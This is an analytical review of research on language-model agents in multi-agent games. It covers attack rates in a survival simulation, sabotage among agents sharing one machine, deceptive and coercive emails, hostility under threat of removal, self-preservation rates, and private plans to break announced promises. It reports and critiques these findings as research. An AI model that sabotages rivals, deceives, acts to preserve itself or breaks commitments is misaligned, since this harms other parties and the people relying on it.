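The researchers calculated what self-interested users would do in the same conditions at different values of γ. At γ = 0.95 the users preserved the reserve, but at 0.90 they drained it. The language models' results fell between those for 0.90 and 0.92. Greater patience thus produced restraint even among self-interested users. However, each simulated user had to choose one fixed policy for the whole game, so it could not take slightly too much in one round and hold back in the next.

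Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues caution that the match does not show that the models have an internal γ, because poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the reserve regrows, or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. Setting the models to reason more did not reliably help. Gemini's average shortfall below the level of fastest regrowth fell from 46% to 10%, but GPT's and Grok's did not improve.

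## Are more capable language models more aggressive?

Most of the harvesting games for language models have no attack action, so they can't be used to test whether stronger models attack more. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a simulation in which agents can kill each other for energy. They concluded that larger models are more aggressive, but their results give little support for this.

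### Two agents with nothing to eat

The simulation is modelled on Sugarscape, a 1996 program in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. In this version, a language model controls each agent. Moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and stepping onto an energy source adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Each agent sees only the squares near it and keeps notes from the last three steps. It can give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. The prompt sets no goal, but it describes these options and the rule that an agent without energy dies.

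In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stood still would survive about 20 steps, and killing the other agent immediately could roughly double that. Masumori and Ikegami ran this test with eight models, then repeated it with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared energy, "game" prompt |
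|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's abstract attributes attack rates above 80% to "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached that level. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released later, never attacked. The models include four pairs of a larger and a smaller version from the same company. Only GPT-4o attacked more often than its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, which never attacked. The two Gemini models attacked equally often under the original prompt, and none of the Claude or GPT-4.1 models attacked.

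Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. Agents had to fetch treasure from behind a strip of poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Masumori and Ikegami call the larger models, walked into the poison in every trial. GPT-4o did so in only a third of trials. If a drive to survive grew with model size, the larger models should have entered the poison least often.

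The added sentence about a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its aggression may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play, but a simpler conclusion is that its behaviour depended heavily on the wording. The sentence changed neither the rules nor the energy an agent would gain by attacking, so an agent that attacked because it had worked out the consequences should have attacked in both versions, unless the sentence changed its goal.

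### Six trials per model

Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but their figures imply six per model and prompt. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one sixth. The paper also gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of times agents shared energy. For Claude Sonnet 4 these are 0.333 and 0.816, the values six trials give if agents shared twice in one trial and never in the other five. Twelve trials could not produce both values. The figures for GPT-4o under the game prompt also fit six trials, with three shares in one trial, as do those for GPT-4.1-mini, with 17 shares in one trial.

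Six trials leave a wide range of possible attack rates. The table gives the exact 95% confidence interval for each result:

| Trials with an attack | Reported rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 0% | 0% to 46% |
| 1 of 6 | 16.7% | 0.4% to 64% |
| 3 of 6 | 50% | 12% to 88% |
| 5 of 6 | 83.3% | 36% to 99.6% |

A model that never attacked in six trials might still have a long-run attack rate of 40%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. That probability is 0.015 for GPT-4o against a model that never attacked, so the difference is probably real. It is 0.55 for GPT-4o against either Gemini model, and 0.18 for a Gemini model against one that never attacked. Even for GPT-4o's large drop under the game prompt, it is 0.08.

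The evidence that larger models are more aggressive is no stronger when the trials are pooled. The larger model in each pair attacked in 8 of 24 trials and the smaller in 3 of 24 (p = 0.17). This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats trials of the same model as independent evidence about size.

GPT-4o attacked again in a longer simulation with up to 60 agents and plenty of energy sources, and so did Gemini 2.5 Flash, the smaller Gemini model. Masumori and Ikegami do not seem to have published a larger sample for the two-agent test. The paper's listing shows only the version they submitted on 18 August 2025.

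Researchers have since tested self-preservation in newer models, but without giving them a rival to attack. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested 15 models in 6,944 episodes in which an agent used tools while talking to a simulated person. Agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro acted to preserve themselves in 64% of episodes, compared with 4% for the newer Gemini 4 Argon. The rate was 61% for Claude Haiku 5.5, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. In both comparisons, the presumably more capable model acted to preserve itself less often.

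### Incompatible tasks on one machine

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports better evidence about actual attacks in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine all three could reach, and none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

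Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's work. These actions count as attacks because they harm a rival or remove it from the contest.

With Mythos 5, the agents ended the conflict with a truce in 98% of runs. A sample of 120 is large enough to put the true rate above 90%. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement.

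Some runs with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview ended in a truce only after one agent had locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated. Anthropic notes that models better at carrying out tasks can also use force more quickly. Counting every lockout during a run could therefore make Mythos 5 look more aggressive than its record of truces suggests.

Some of the Mythos 5 settlements were elaborate, with agents agreeing to test which programming language ran fastest and the losers giving up their assignments. Although the agent working in Rust had stopped attacking its rivals, it still tried to beat them by looking for tests that would seem neutral but that Rust was likely to win.

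All three agents in a run were copies of one model, which may have made a truce easier to reach, since copies are likely to find the same proposals reasonable. The models differ in training as well as capability, so the improvement could come from Anthropic's efforts to make newer models behave better.

### Hostile language under threat of removal

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured verbal aggression. Groups of models debated a question, some under a rule that only one agent could win and the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another model then scored each answer for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and belittling of opponents.

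In debates on social topics among Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, the threat of removal raised the average hostility score from 0.27 to 1.18. Adding a judge that gave fair feedback on the task lowered it to 0.71. The same four models took part throughout, so changing the rules alone more than quadrupled hostility.

Ma and colleagues compared ten models from the top of LMArena, a site that ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the top-ranked model and the most competitive, while GPT-5, which they call the second best, was fairly restrained. They conclude in one place that general capability does not indicate how competitive a model will be, and in another that the two are weakly correlated. Ten models from the top of a single ranking differ too little in capability to show which conclusion is right.

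### Larger gains and larger shares

An agent can also do well at a rival's expense without attacking, by negotiating a better deal. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models to test whether a stronger negotiator increases the total gain or takes more of it from a weaker partner. They measured capability by LMArena rating. In the three games, agents divided a set of items, bargained over a treaty, or decided which shared projects to fund.

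Stronger models found better deals and also took a larger share of them. Suppose two weak agents find a deal worth 10 and take 5 each. A stronger agent then replaces one of them and finds a deal worth 14. If the stronger agent takes 8, the weaker one gets 6 and both sides gain. If it takes 10, the weaker one gets 4, which is less than before. Zhang and colleagues found that play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models.

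The result depended on the game. Differences in capability were less disruptive in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. A thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) ranks the games somewhat differently and reports the clearest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in diplomatic agreements. In the project game, agents instead had more trouble coordinating when money was scarce. The ranking of the games is therefore less certain than the finding that results differ between them.

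The thesis also defines a fair share. For the first two games, it is what each side gets under the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. This is an even split if both would get nothing without a deal and value the items equally. For shared projects, each agent's fair contribution depends on how much it values the project. An agent that gets more than its fair share has exploited its partner by this measure, even if the partner agreed to the deal and gained from it.

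Zhang and colleagues also let models reason more before acting, but this did not reliably improve their bargaining results. The amount of reasoning models could do in a game therefore does not fully explain why higher-rated models negotiated better.

In a simulated market, stronger models were no more likely to mistreat weaker ones. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents came from 13 leading models, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade deception. About 12.6% of the emails contained a threat, a proposal to fix prices, manipulation or, most often, a false claim.

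A model's rank by profit did not predict how often its agents sent misleading or coercive emails, and Li and colleagues found no evidence that stronger models targeted weaker ones. An agent's circumstances were a better predictor. The odds of sending such an email were 1.58 times as high when an agent was low on stock, and 1.65 times as high when it had received one from the other agent. The researchers caution that these associations may not be causal.

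Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models take more, while Li and colleagues' suggest that stronger models behave no worse. Both can be true, because a skilled negotiator can take a larger share without lying or threatening. Whether stronger models are more aggressive therefore depends on whether aggression means taking a larger share or behaving worse.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 18 models on eight aspects of teamwork, one of which was handling conflict. Models that did better on the other seven aspects gave in to a teammate's pressure more often (r = 0.53). Weaker models more often held firm but missed the best deal. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did so in 28% of runs, compared with 5% for the leading models. When the teammate applied no pressure, the stronger models gave in less often than the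 weaker ones (r = −0.61).

### Instructions to exploit

The researchers in these studies mostly let the agents choose how to behave. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead told six models to take either a collective or an exploitative attitude when writing strategies for three group games. The strategies became computer programs that chose whether to cooperate or defect in each of 20 rounds. With 512 programs for each model and attitude, the researchers could test groups of up to 256 players.

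They mainly conclude that newer models tend to produce worse results for the group when told to put their own gain first. In one game, players could contribute to a fund that was doubled and shared equally. When every player used an exploitative program from Claude Haiku 4.5, no player contributed and the group earned the minimum possible. Exploitative programs from the older DeepSeek R1 still cooperated enough to earn a good result.

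Part of the difference comes from how closely the models followed instructions. Mistral 7B, the smallest model, wrote almost the same programs whichever attitude it was prompted to take. Its groups did better than Claude's when told to exploit because it largely did not follow the instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed both instructions closely. In a game with a shared stock, it was the only model whose collective programs earned the maximum at every group size.

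Age was also not a very good measure of capability. The three newest models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, are smaller than the more powerful models their developers also sell. Unlike Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, they reason before they answer. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of a model's age from the effects of its size, use of reasoning and readiness to follow instructions.

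The shared-stock game gives a hint about foresight because its rules make the losses from greed easy to calculate. In a group of four, players who all cooperate earn 2 each per round, or 40 over the game. If all four defect in the first round, they take 4 each and nothing grows back. A lone defector among three steady cooperators earns about 46, so exploitation is worthwhile only if others hold back. Yet groups with a majority of exploitative programs from Claude, Gemini or GPT came close to the worst possible result. Those programs either didn't account for the collapse or relied on the other players to prevent it.

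Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copied whichever model and attitude earned the most. With groups of 64, exploitative programs won every simulation of all three games, and the winning programs were nearly always from Claude. With groups of four, collective programs won every simulation of the shared-stock game, because groups made up entirely of collective programs had a good chance of forming and did far better than other groups.

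*Not a Monolith* (2026) used a similar method to compare newer models from four Chinese companies in a repeated two-player dilemma. When two programs written under an aggressive prompt met, their cooperation scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were 0.28 for GLM-5.1, 0.12 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.03 for Kimi K2.5 and 0 for Qwen3-Max. Programs written under cooperative or neutral prompts almost always cooperated with one another. The models thus differed mainly in how they carried out an instruction to be aggressive.

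### Withholding free help

A model can also fail to cooperate when it has nothing to gain from defecting. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of a model different pieces of information and tasks that each required several pieces. An agent could send a piece without penalty and keep its own copy. They instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, so an agent that withheld information harmed the group without benefiting itself.

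The researchers tested eight models over 20 rounds and compared them with a simple program that always asked, always shared and submitted each task as soon as it was finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as the program, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 65%, o3-mini 50% and o3 17%. The correlation between a model's rating and its performance was 0.16. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result does not show that capability is irrelevant.

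Yadav and colleagues automated one half of each exchange to distinguish unwillingness from incompetence. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could do the tasks. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. In its private reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to bargain with, although the game had no trading. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output.

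The much-quoted gap between o3 and the weaker o3-mini is less informative than it seems. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but when the system made the requests, it scored 17%, almost as low as o3. Something about the automated requests, perhaps their number, seems to have disrupted o3-mini, so a low score in this test may not always mean that a model was unwilling to help.

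o3's bargaining may even have involved some foresight. Holding back information now to get something later is a plan, but it relied on a wrong prediction, since others would have sent what o3 needed anyway if they followed their instructions.

### Crowding a shared resource

In Johnson's *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, seven agents each decide every round whether to request a limited resource. If the requests stay within capacity, agents that made a request gain a point and the others lose one. If requests exceed capacity, the scores are reversed. Agents cannot attack or take anything from each other, so over-requesting is congestion rather than aggression.

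The agents ran on small, old language models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. "Intelligence" here does not mean a larger model. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication in the group:

1. Each agent requests the resource at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents.
2. The agents are identical and learn from their results.
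3. The agents run on different models but do not learn.
4. The agents run on different models and learn.
5. The agents also form groups with others that behave similarly.

When the ratio of capacity to agents was below about 0.5, the random agents overloaded the resource least and the identical learners most. Above that ratio, the two most sophisticated levels did best, and overload fell almost to zero. By this reasoning, seven cars sharing two charging points (a ratio of 0.29) would do better with simple software, but if they had five charging points (0.71), they would do better with diverse software that learns.

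The change comes from how widely demand swings. If all seven agents act alike, demand jumps between zero and seven. If they split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent acting alone, demand stays near three or four. A group of three fits within a capacity of four but not two. In a test with 15 agents, grouping reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 and raised it by 8.9 points at 0.67, where the groups left capacity unused.

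The comparison is less surprising because the random agents had an advantage. They made requests with a probability chosen so that average demand exactly matched capacity, whereas the learning agents did not know the capacity and had to adapt to it. Even so, random requests would overload the resource in about 32% of rounds at a capacity of two.

The most successful agents won mostly by staying out rather than by being greedy. At a capacity of one, the group overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet these agents scored in 84.2%. Only 8.5% of rounds rewarded a request, so they must have scored by staying out in at least three quarters of rounds, on average. Johnson also cites a test by Mori and colleagues, in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 coordinated worse than the small models. That test comes closer to comparing capability, but the harm is still congestion.

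### Whether stronger models look further ahead

None of these researchers measured how far ahead their agents looked and then compared it with how aggressively the agents behaved. Several recorded something related:

| Study | Closest evidence on foresight | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | The agents' written thoughts | How many steps ahead those thoughts reached |
| Anthropic | A suggestion that better models foresee how others will react | Any test of that suggestion |
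| Ma and colleagues | None | Any measure of planning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning budget | Whether extra reasoning went into later moves |
| Li and colleagues | Reasoning before each email, checked for intent to deceive | How far ahead the agents planned |
| Willis and colleagues | Programs that had to last 20 rounds | Whether a model had predicted the results of its program |
| Yadav and colleagues | Private reasoning, searched for talk of bargaining | Whether the agents' predictions were accurate |
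| Johnson | Forecasts of demand in the next round | Any change in how far ahead agents forecast |

A card-game tournament offers the best evidence that stronger models look further ahead. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new betting games by computer and had 12 models play more than 40,000 matches. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which joined in September 2026. For each game, the researchers used simulations to estimate how much the best action depended on what would happen later in the deal.

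The gap between the best and worst models was largest in games where later events mattered most, which is where looking ahead should help most. It was 1.8 chips per game in the third of the games where later events mattered least, 3.0 in the middle third and 5.0 in the top third. Higher stakes explain some of this increase. On the eight most complex games, the gap was 1.7 times its usual size, but only 1.35 times after adjusting for stakes.

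This result supports the first step in the popular claim, that more capable models have more foresight. It differs from Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger models won at four-in-a-row by considering more first moves, but *GENSTRAT* measured a property of the games, not the number of moves a model considered. The newest models were not clearly better than those from the spring. Claude Fable 5.1 scored the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-6 Astra's small lead over GPT-5.4 was within the margin of error.

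The tournament cannot test the rest of the claim because one player's gain in these games is always the other's loss. A player has no opportunity to cooperate and no reason to show restraint, so foresight can only help it win.

When restraint is an option, some recent models seem not to calculate its value. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), players paid into a fund and risked a loss if the total fell short. When the other players each paid a fair share, a player trying to earn the most should have paid nothing if the risk was low and a full share if it was high. None of the five models tested, which included Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, changed its total payment by more than 2 units between low and high risk. The models played perfectly in 186 of 1,000 games against scripted partners, and in all 186 the best choice happened to be the fair share.

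## Does more reasoning make a language model defect?

Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training and readiness to follow instructions. Some researchers have instead kept the game the same and varied how much a model reasons before it acts, or how much of the past it can see. More reasoning often led to more defection. But a model can reason at length about the current round without considering later ones, and in that case its defection comes from too little foresight.

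### The best move for one round

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game. Four players start with 100 points each, and each either contributes all of them to a group project or keeps them. The project doubles the contributions and splits the total equally among all four players, so a contribution of 100 points returns only 50 to the contributor.

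| Player's choice | Earnings if the other three contribute | Earnings if the other three keep |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 200 | 50 |
| Keep | 250 | 100 |

A player earns 50 more by keeping the points, whatever the others do, but all four earn twice as much when everyone contributes as when nobody does.

Now suppose the game lasts two rounds. The other three contribute in the first round, then either copy this player's first move or contribute again regardless:

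| Player's two moves | Total if the others copy | Total if the others always contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute, contribute | 400 | 400 |
| Contribute, keep | 450 | 450 |
| Keep, contribute | 300 | 450 |
| Keep, keep | 350 | 500 |

A player that considers only the current round keeps its points. A player that considers both rounds contributes in the first if it expects the others to copy it, and keeps its points in both if it expects no response. If the second round is uncertain and the others will copy, contributing in the first is worthwhile when the chance of a second round is above one third. A model that defects may therefore have considered only the current round, or it may have considered both and predicted that the others would not respond.

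### Six games played once

Li and Shirado first had GPT-4o play a single round of this game, with 100 trials per condition. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning. Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58%.

The model was the same throughout, so the extra reasoning caused the change. But it may have changed the model's goal as well as how much the model thought. Although the prompt did not tell GPT-4o to maximise its own points, in one example the last of its five reasoning steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. None of the five steps concerned later rounds.

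The researchers then compared four pairs of models with and without built-in reasoning. In the Dictator Game, the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can give its partner 100 points, which double on the way. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with it:

| Models | Share given in Dictator Game | Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
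|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off and on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but turning on the extended thinking setting in Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered it by only 4 and 6 percentage points in the two social dilemmas. This is the cleanest comparison because it uses the same model both times, while the other pairs are separate models whose training may differ in other ways.

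The reasoning versions gave less in the Dictator Game. Foresight cannot explain this, because the partner makes no move to predict. Reasoning seems to have made these versions put less weight on the partner's earnings, which could also account for some of the defection in the other games.

All these games were one-shot, lasting a single round. The prompts described "future interaction" as uncertain, so a model could have allowed for a second round, but it was not told to expect one.

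The other three games tested whether models would give up points to punish unfair behaviour. In one, the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who had given it nothing. GPT-4o did so in 13% of trials and o1 in 4%. When a player had taken points from someone else, GPT-4o punished that player in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. Punishing harms another player, so o1 was less aggressive than GPT-4o even though it defected more. In the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, the reasoning versions punished less in some games and more in others.

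### The public goods game over ten rounds

Li and Shirado also had groups of GPT-4o and o1 agents play the public goods game for ten rounds, without telling the agents in advance that the game would repeat. After each round, the agents learned the result and that they would play again with the same group.

Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained an average of 3,932 points, close to the 4,000 they would have gained if everyone had contributed every time. Groups of four o1 agents gained 740 and contributed about 20% of the time throughout. In groups with two of each, overall cooperation fell from 57.5% to below 50%. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by contributing less, but groups with more o1 agents earned less in total.

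This is better evidence of short-sightedness than the one-shot games, because after a round or two the agents had good reason to expect more rounds. It is still not conclusive, because an o1 agent playing with other o1 agents would have been right to predict that few would contribute, and its own contribution might not have changed that. When o1 played with GPT-4o, it became more cooperative over the rounds, so it was responding to what the others did.

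### Paying to reward or punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a longer game, in which seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent first joined a group with or without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to the group's project. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally within the group. Every agent also had another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave another member one token or took three away.

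Each agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed. A reward only moves a token from one agent to another, so without punishment, average earnings would depend only on contributions. The third column shows what that average would be, and the difference between it and actual earnings is roughly the amount lost to punishment.

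| Model | Tokens contributed | Expected earnings without punishment | Actual earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
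| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 |

All five reasoning setups contributed less than any of the four ordinary models. But within o3-mini, where only the reasoning setting changed, more reasoning led to larger contributions and more punishment. Punishment cost about 2 tokens per agent per round at the low setting and over 10 at the high one. With high reasoning, o3-mini agents earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed.

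More reasoning made o3-mini defect less and attack more, the reverse of what happened when Li and Shirado compared GPT-4o with o1. The trend from low to medium is more reliable than the sharp loss at the high setting, because the high setting and o1-preview had only one run each, while the others had five. Extra reasoning did not reliably improve earnings, just as larger reasoning budgets did not in negotiation.

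The agents knew that the game repeated and could see results from up to five earlier rounds. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reshuffled the agents' ID numbers every round, so an agent could not recognise another agent that had cheated or helped it before, and could only influence the group as a whole. This gives even a patient agent less reason to contribute.

The agents also explained each choice. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, and that others were unlikely to contribute more without sanctions. A Llama agent that contributed all its tokens expected this to influence who would reward or punish it in the next stage of the same round. Both agents gave some thought to how others would behave later, but they predicted different responses.

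GPT-4o sorted the explanations into 15 categories. Among groups that became more cooperative, 92% of explanations for contributions included an argument for cooperation, compared with 28% among groups that increasingly defected. The defecting groups mentioned free-riding (28% against 0.1%) and equilibrium reasoning (36% against 4%) more often. None of the categories covered how many rounds ahead an agent had looked.

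### When agents see more of the past

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents a clear reason to think about later rounds by telling them in the prompt that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another, that the other player would see their choice, and that they should maximise their long-run total. Copies of seven open-weight models played four games for up to 500 rounds. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

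The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a Trust Game in which both players move at once, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player claims between 2 and 5 points. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gains 2 extra points and the higher claimant loses 2. Cooperating means claiming 5.

Cooperation fell as the visible history grew longer in 18 of the 28 pairings of model and game. The table gives examples of cooperation rates when agents reasoned in writing:

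| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 73% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0% | 100% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
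| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Trust Game | 5% | 100% | 98% | 90% | 98% |

A model that kept cooperating in one game could fail to do so in another, so the results do not divide the models into far-sighted and short-sighted ones.

The content of the history mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of 80 visible rounds in the Trust Game with invented records of cooperation, agents cooperated much more, even though the history was just as long. With a long memory, one defection stays in view for 80 rounds and can keep prompting retaliation. In the folk theorem, retaliation makes cooperation stable, but it harms the players when they never forgive.

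The models also played without writing out any reasoning. When they could not see past rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, written reasoning lowered cooperation in all seven models. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 99.9% to 2.7%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 100% to 36%. When the models could see one past round, all seven cooperated at least 99% of the time while reasoning. Reasoning therefore made them defect more often when they had no history to respond to, but not in general.

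That could be short-sightedness, since in the Trust Game with no history, Gemma compared only the current round's payoffs and defected "to maximize potential gain while mitigating risk". But an agent that couldn't see past rounds might also have inferred that its partner couldn't either, despite what the prompt said. Defecting would then be sensible however far ahead the agent looked, because its partner couldn't reward cooperation or punish defection.

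With 80 rounds of history, cooperation was lower with reasoning than without it in 17 of the 28 pairings, higher in four and the same in seven. The largest drop was Llama-3.3-70B's in the Trust Game, from 100% to 7%. But in the public goods game, reasoning raised Gemma's cooperation from 0% to 53%.

Cooperation without reasoning was also sometimes erratic. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Llama-4-Scout cooperated in 0.7% of rounds when it could see two past rounds, in 99.3% when it could see three, and in none when it could see five. Those rates are hard to explain by any consistent view of the game, so a model that often cooperates without reasoning does not necessarily understand why cooperation is beneficial.

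### Training a model to consider the future

Some of the written reasoning in Liu and colleagues' experiment extended beyond the current round. In the Traveler's Dilemma, Llama-4-Scout calculated that claiming 4 instead of 5 could earn it 6 points immediately, but also wrote that its partner might retaliate and start a downward spiral. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that encouraging others to contribute would raise everyone's long-run average. But with 80 rounds of history, the same model sometimes just restated the last round's result and defected again.

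To test whether such reasoning caused cooperation, the researchers collected examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game and used them to fine-tune Mistral-7B. They then tested it on all four games. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rates changed as follows:

| Game | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85% | 100% |
| Public goods | 50% | 100% |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 17% | 96% |
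| Trust Game | 35% | 100% |

The model improved in three games that were not in its training data, which suggests that it learned more than which move to make. But it may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. The researchers chose training examples by their style of reasoning, regardless of the final choice, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation.

Their list of forward-looking terms is also a problem because it includes "win-win", "forgive" and phrases about mutual cooperation alongside "future" and "long-term". Reasoning in the pairings that kept cooperating scored higher on this measure than reasoning in the others (0.50 against 0.34 with 80 rounds of history). But cooperating agents naturally write about cooperation, so the measure partly counts the behaviour it is supposed to explain. An agent that looked 50 rounds ahead and decided to exploit a partner who never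 retaliates could get a low score.

If the fine-tuned model learned foresight, it should defect against a partner that always cooperates or always defects, because cooperating would gain it nothing later. But the researchers tested it only with copies of itself.

### Newer reasoning models

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) comes closer to that test, because the models played against partners with different strategies. It reports that Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionist ones, which try to earn more than the other player. Reasoning models responded to the partner's strategy more strongly than non-reasoning models did. They also cooperated every time in a harmony game, where cooperating is best for each player even in a single round, while the non-reasoning models did not.

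Reasoning made these models better at recognizing when cooperation would benefit them, at least with these partners, but it did not make them uncooperative. But adjusting to a partner takes less foresight than planning several rounds ahead, because an agent can do it by copying the partner's recent moves.

Newer models also differ greatly in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of strategic depth, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Anthropic's models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time and Google's 8% to 57%. Models with similar strategic ability can therefore defect at very different rates. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated to build trust and then defected in the tenth and final round, as a selfish player who looked ahead might do.

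### Plans to break a promise

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five copies of a model play six games for ten rounds, with 20 runs of each game. In every round, each agent privately wrote down what it would do and what it would announce, then made its announcement, and chose an action after hearing the others. The table shows how often agents did something other than what they had announced and, in brackets, the share of those departures that the private plan had already described.

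| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: share a bill and order cheap or expensive food | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar: go out, but gain only if fewer than half do | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
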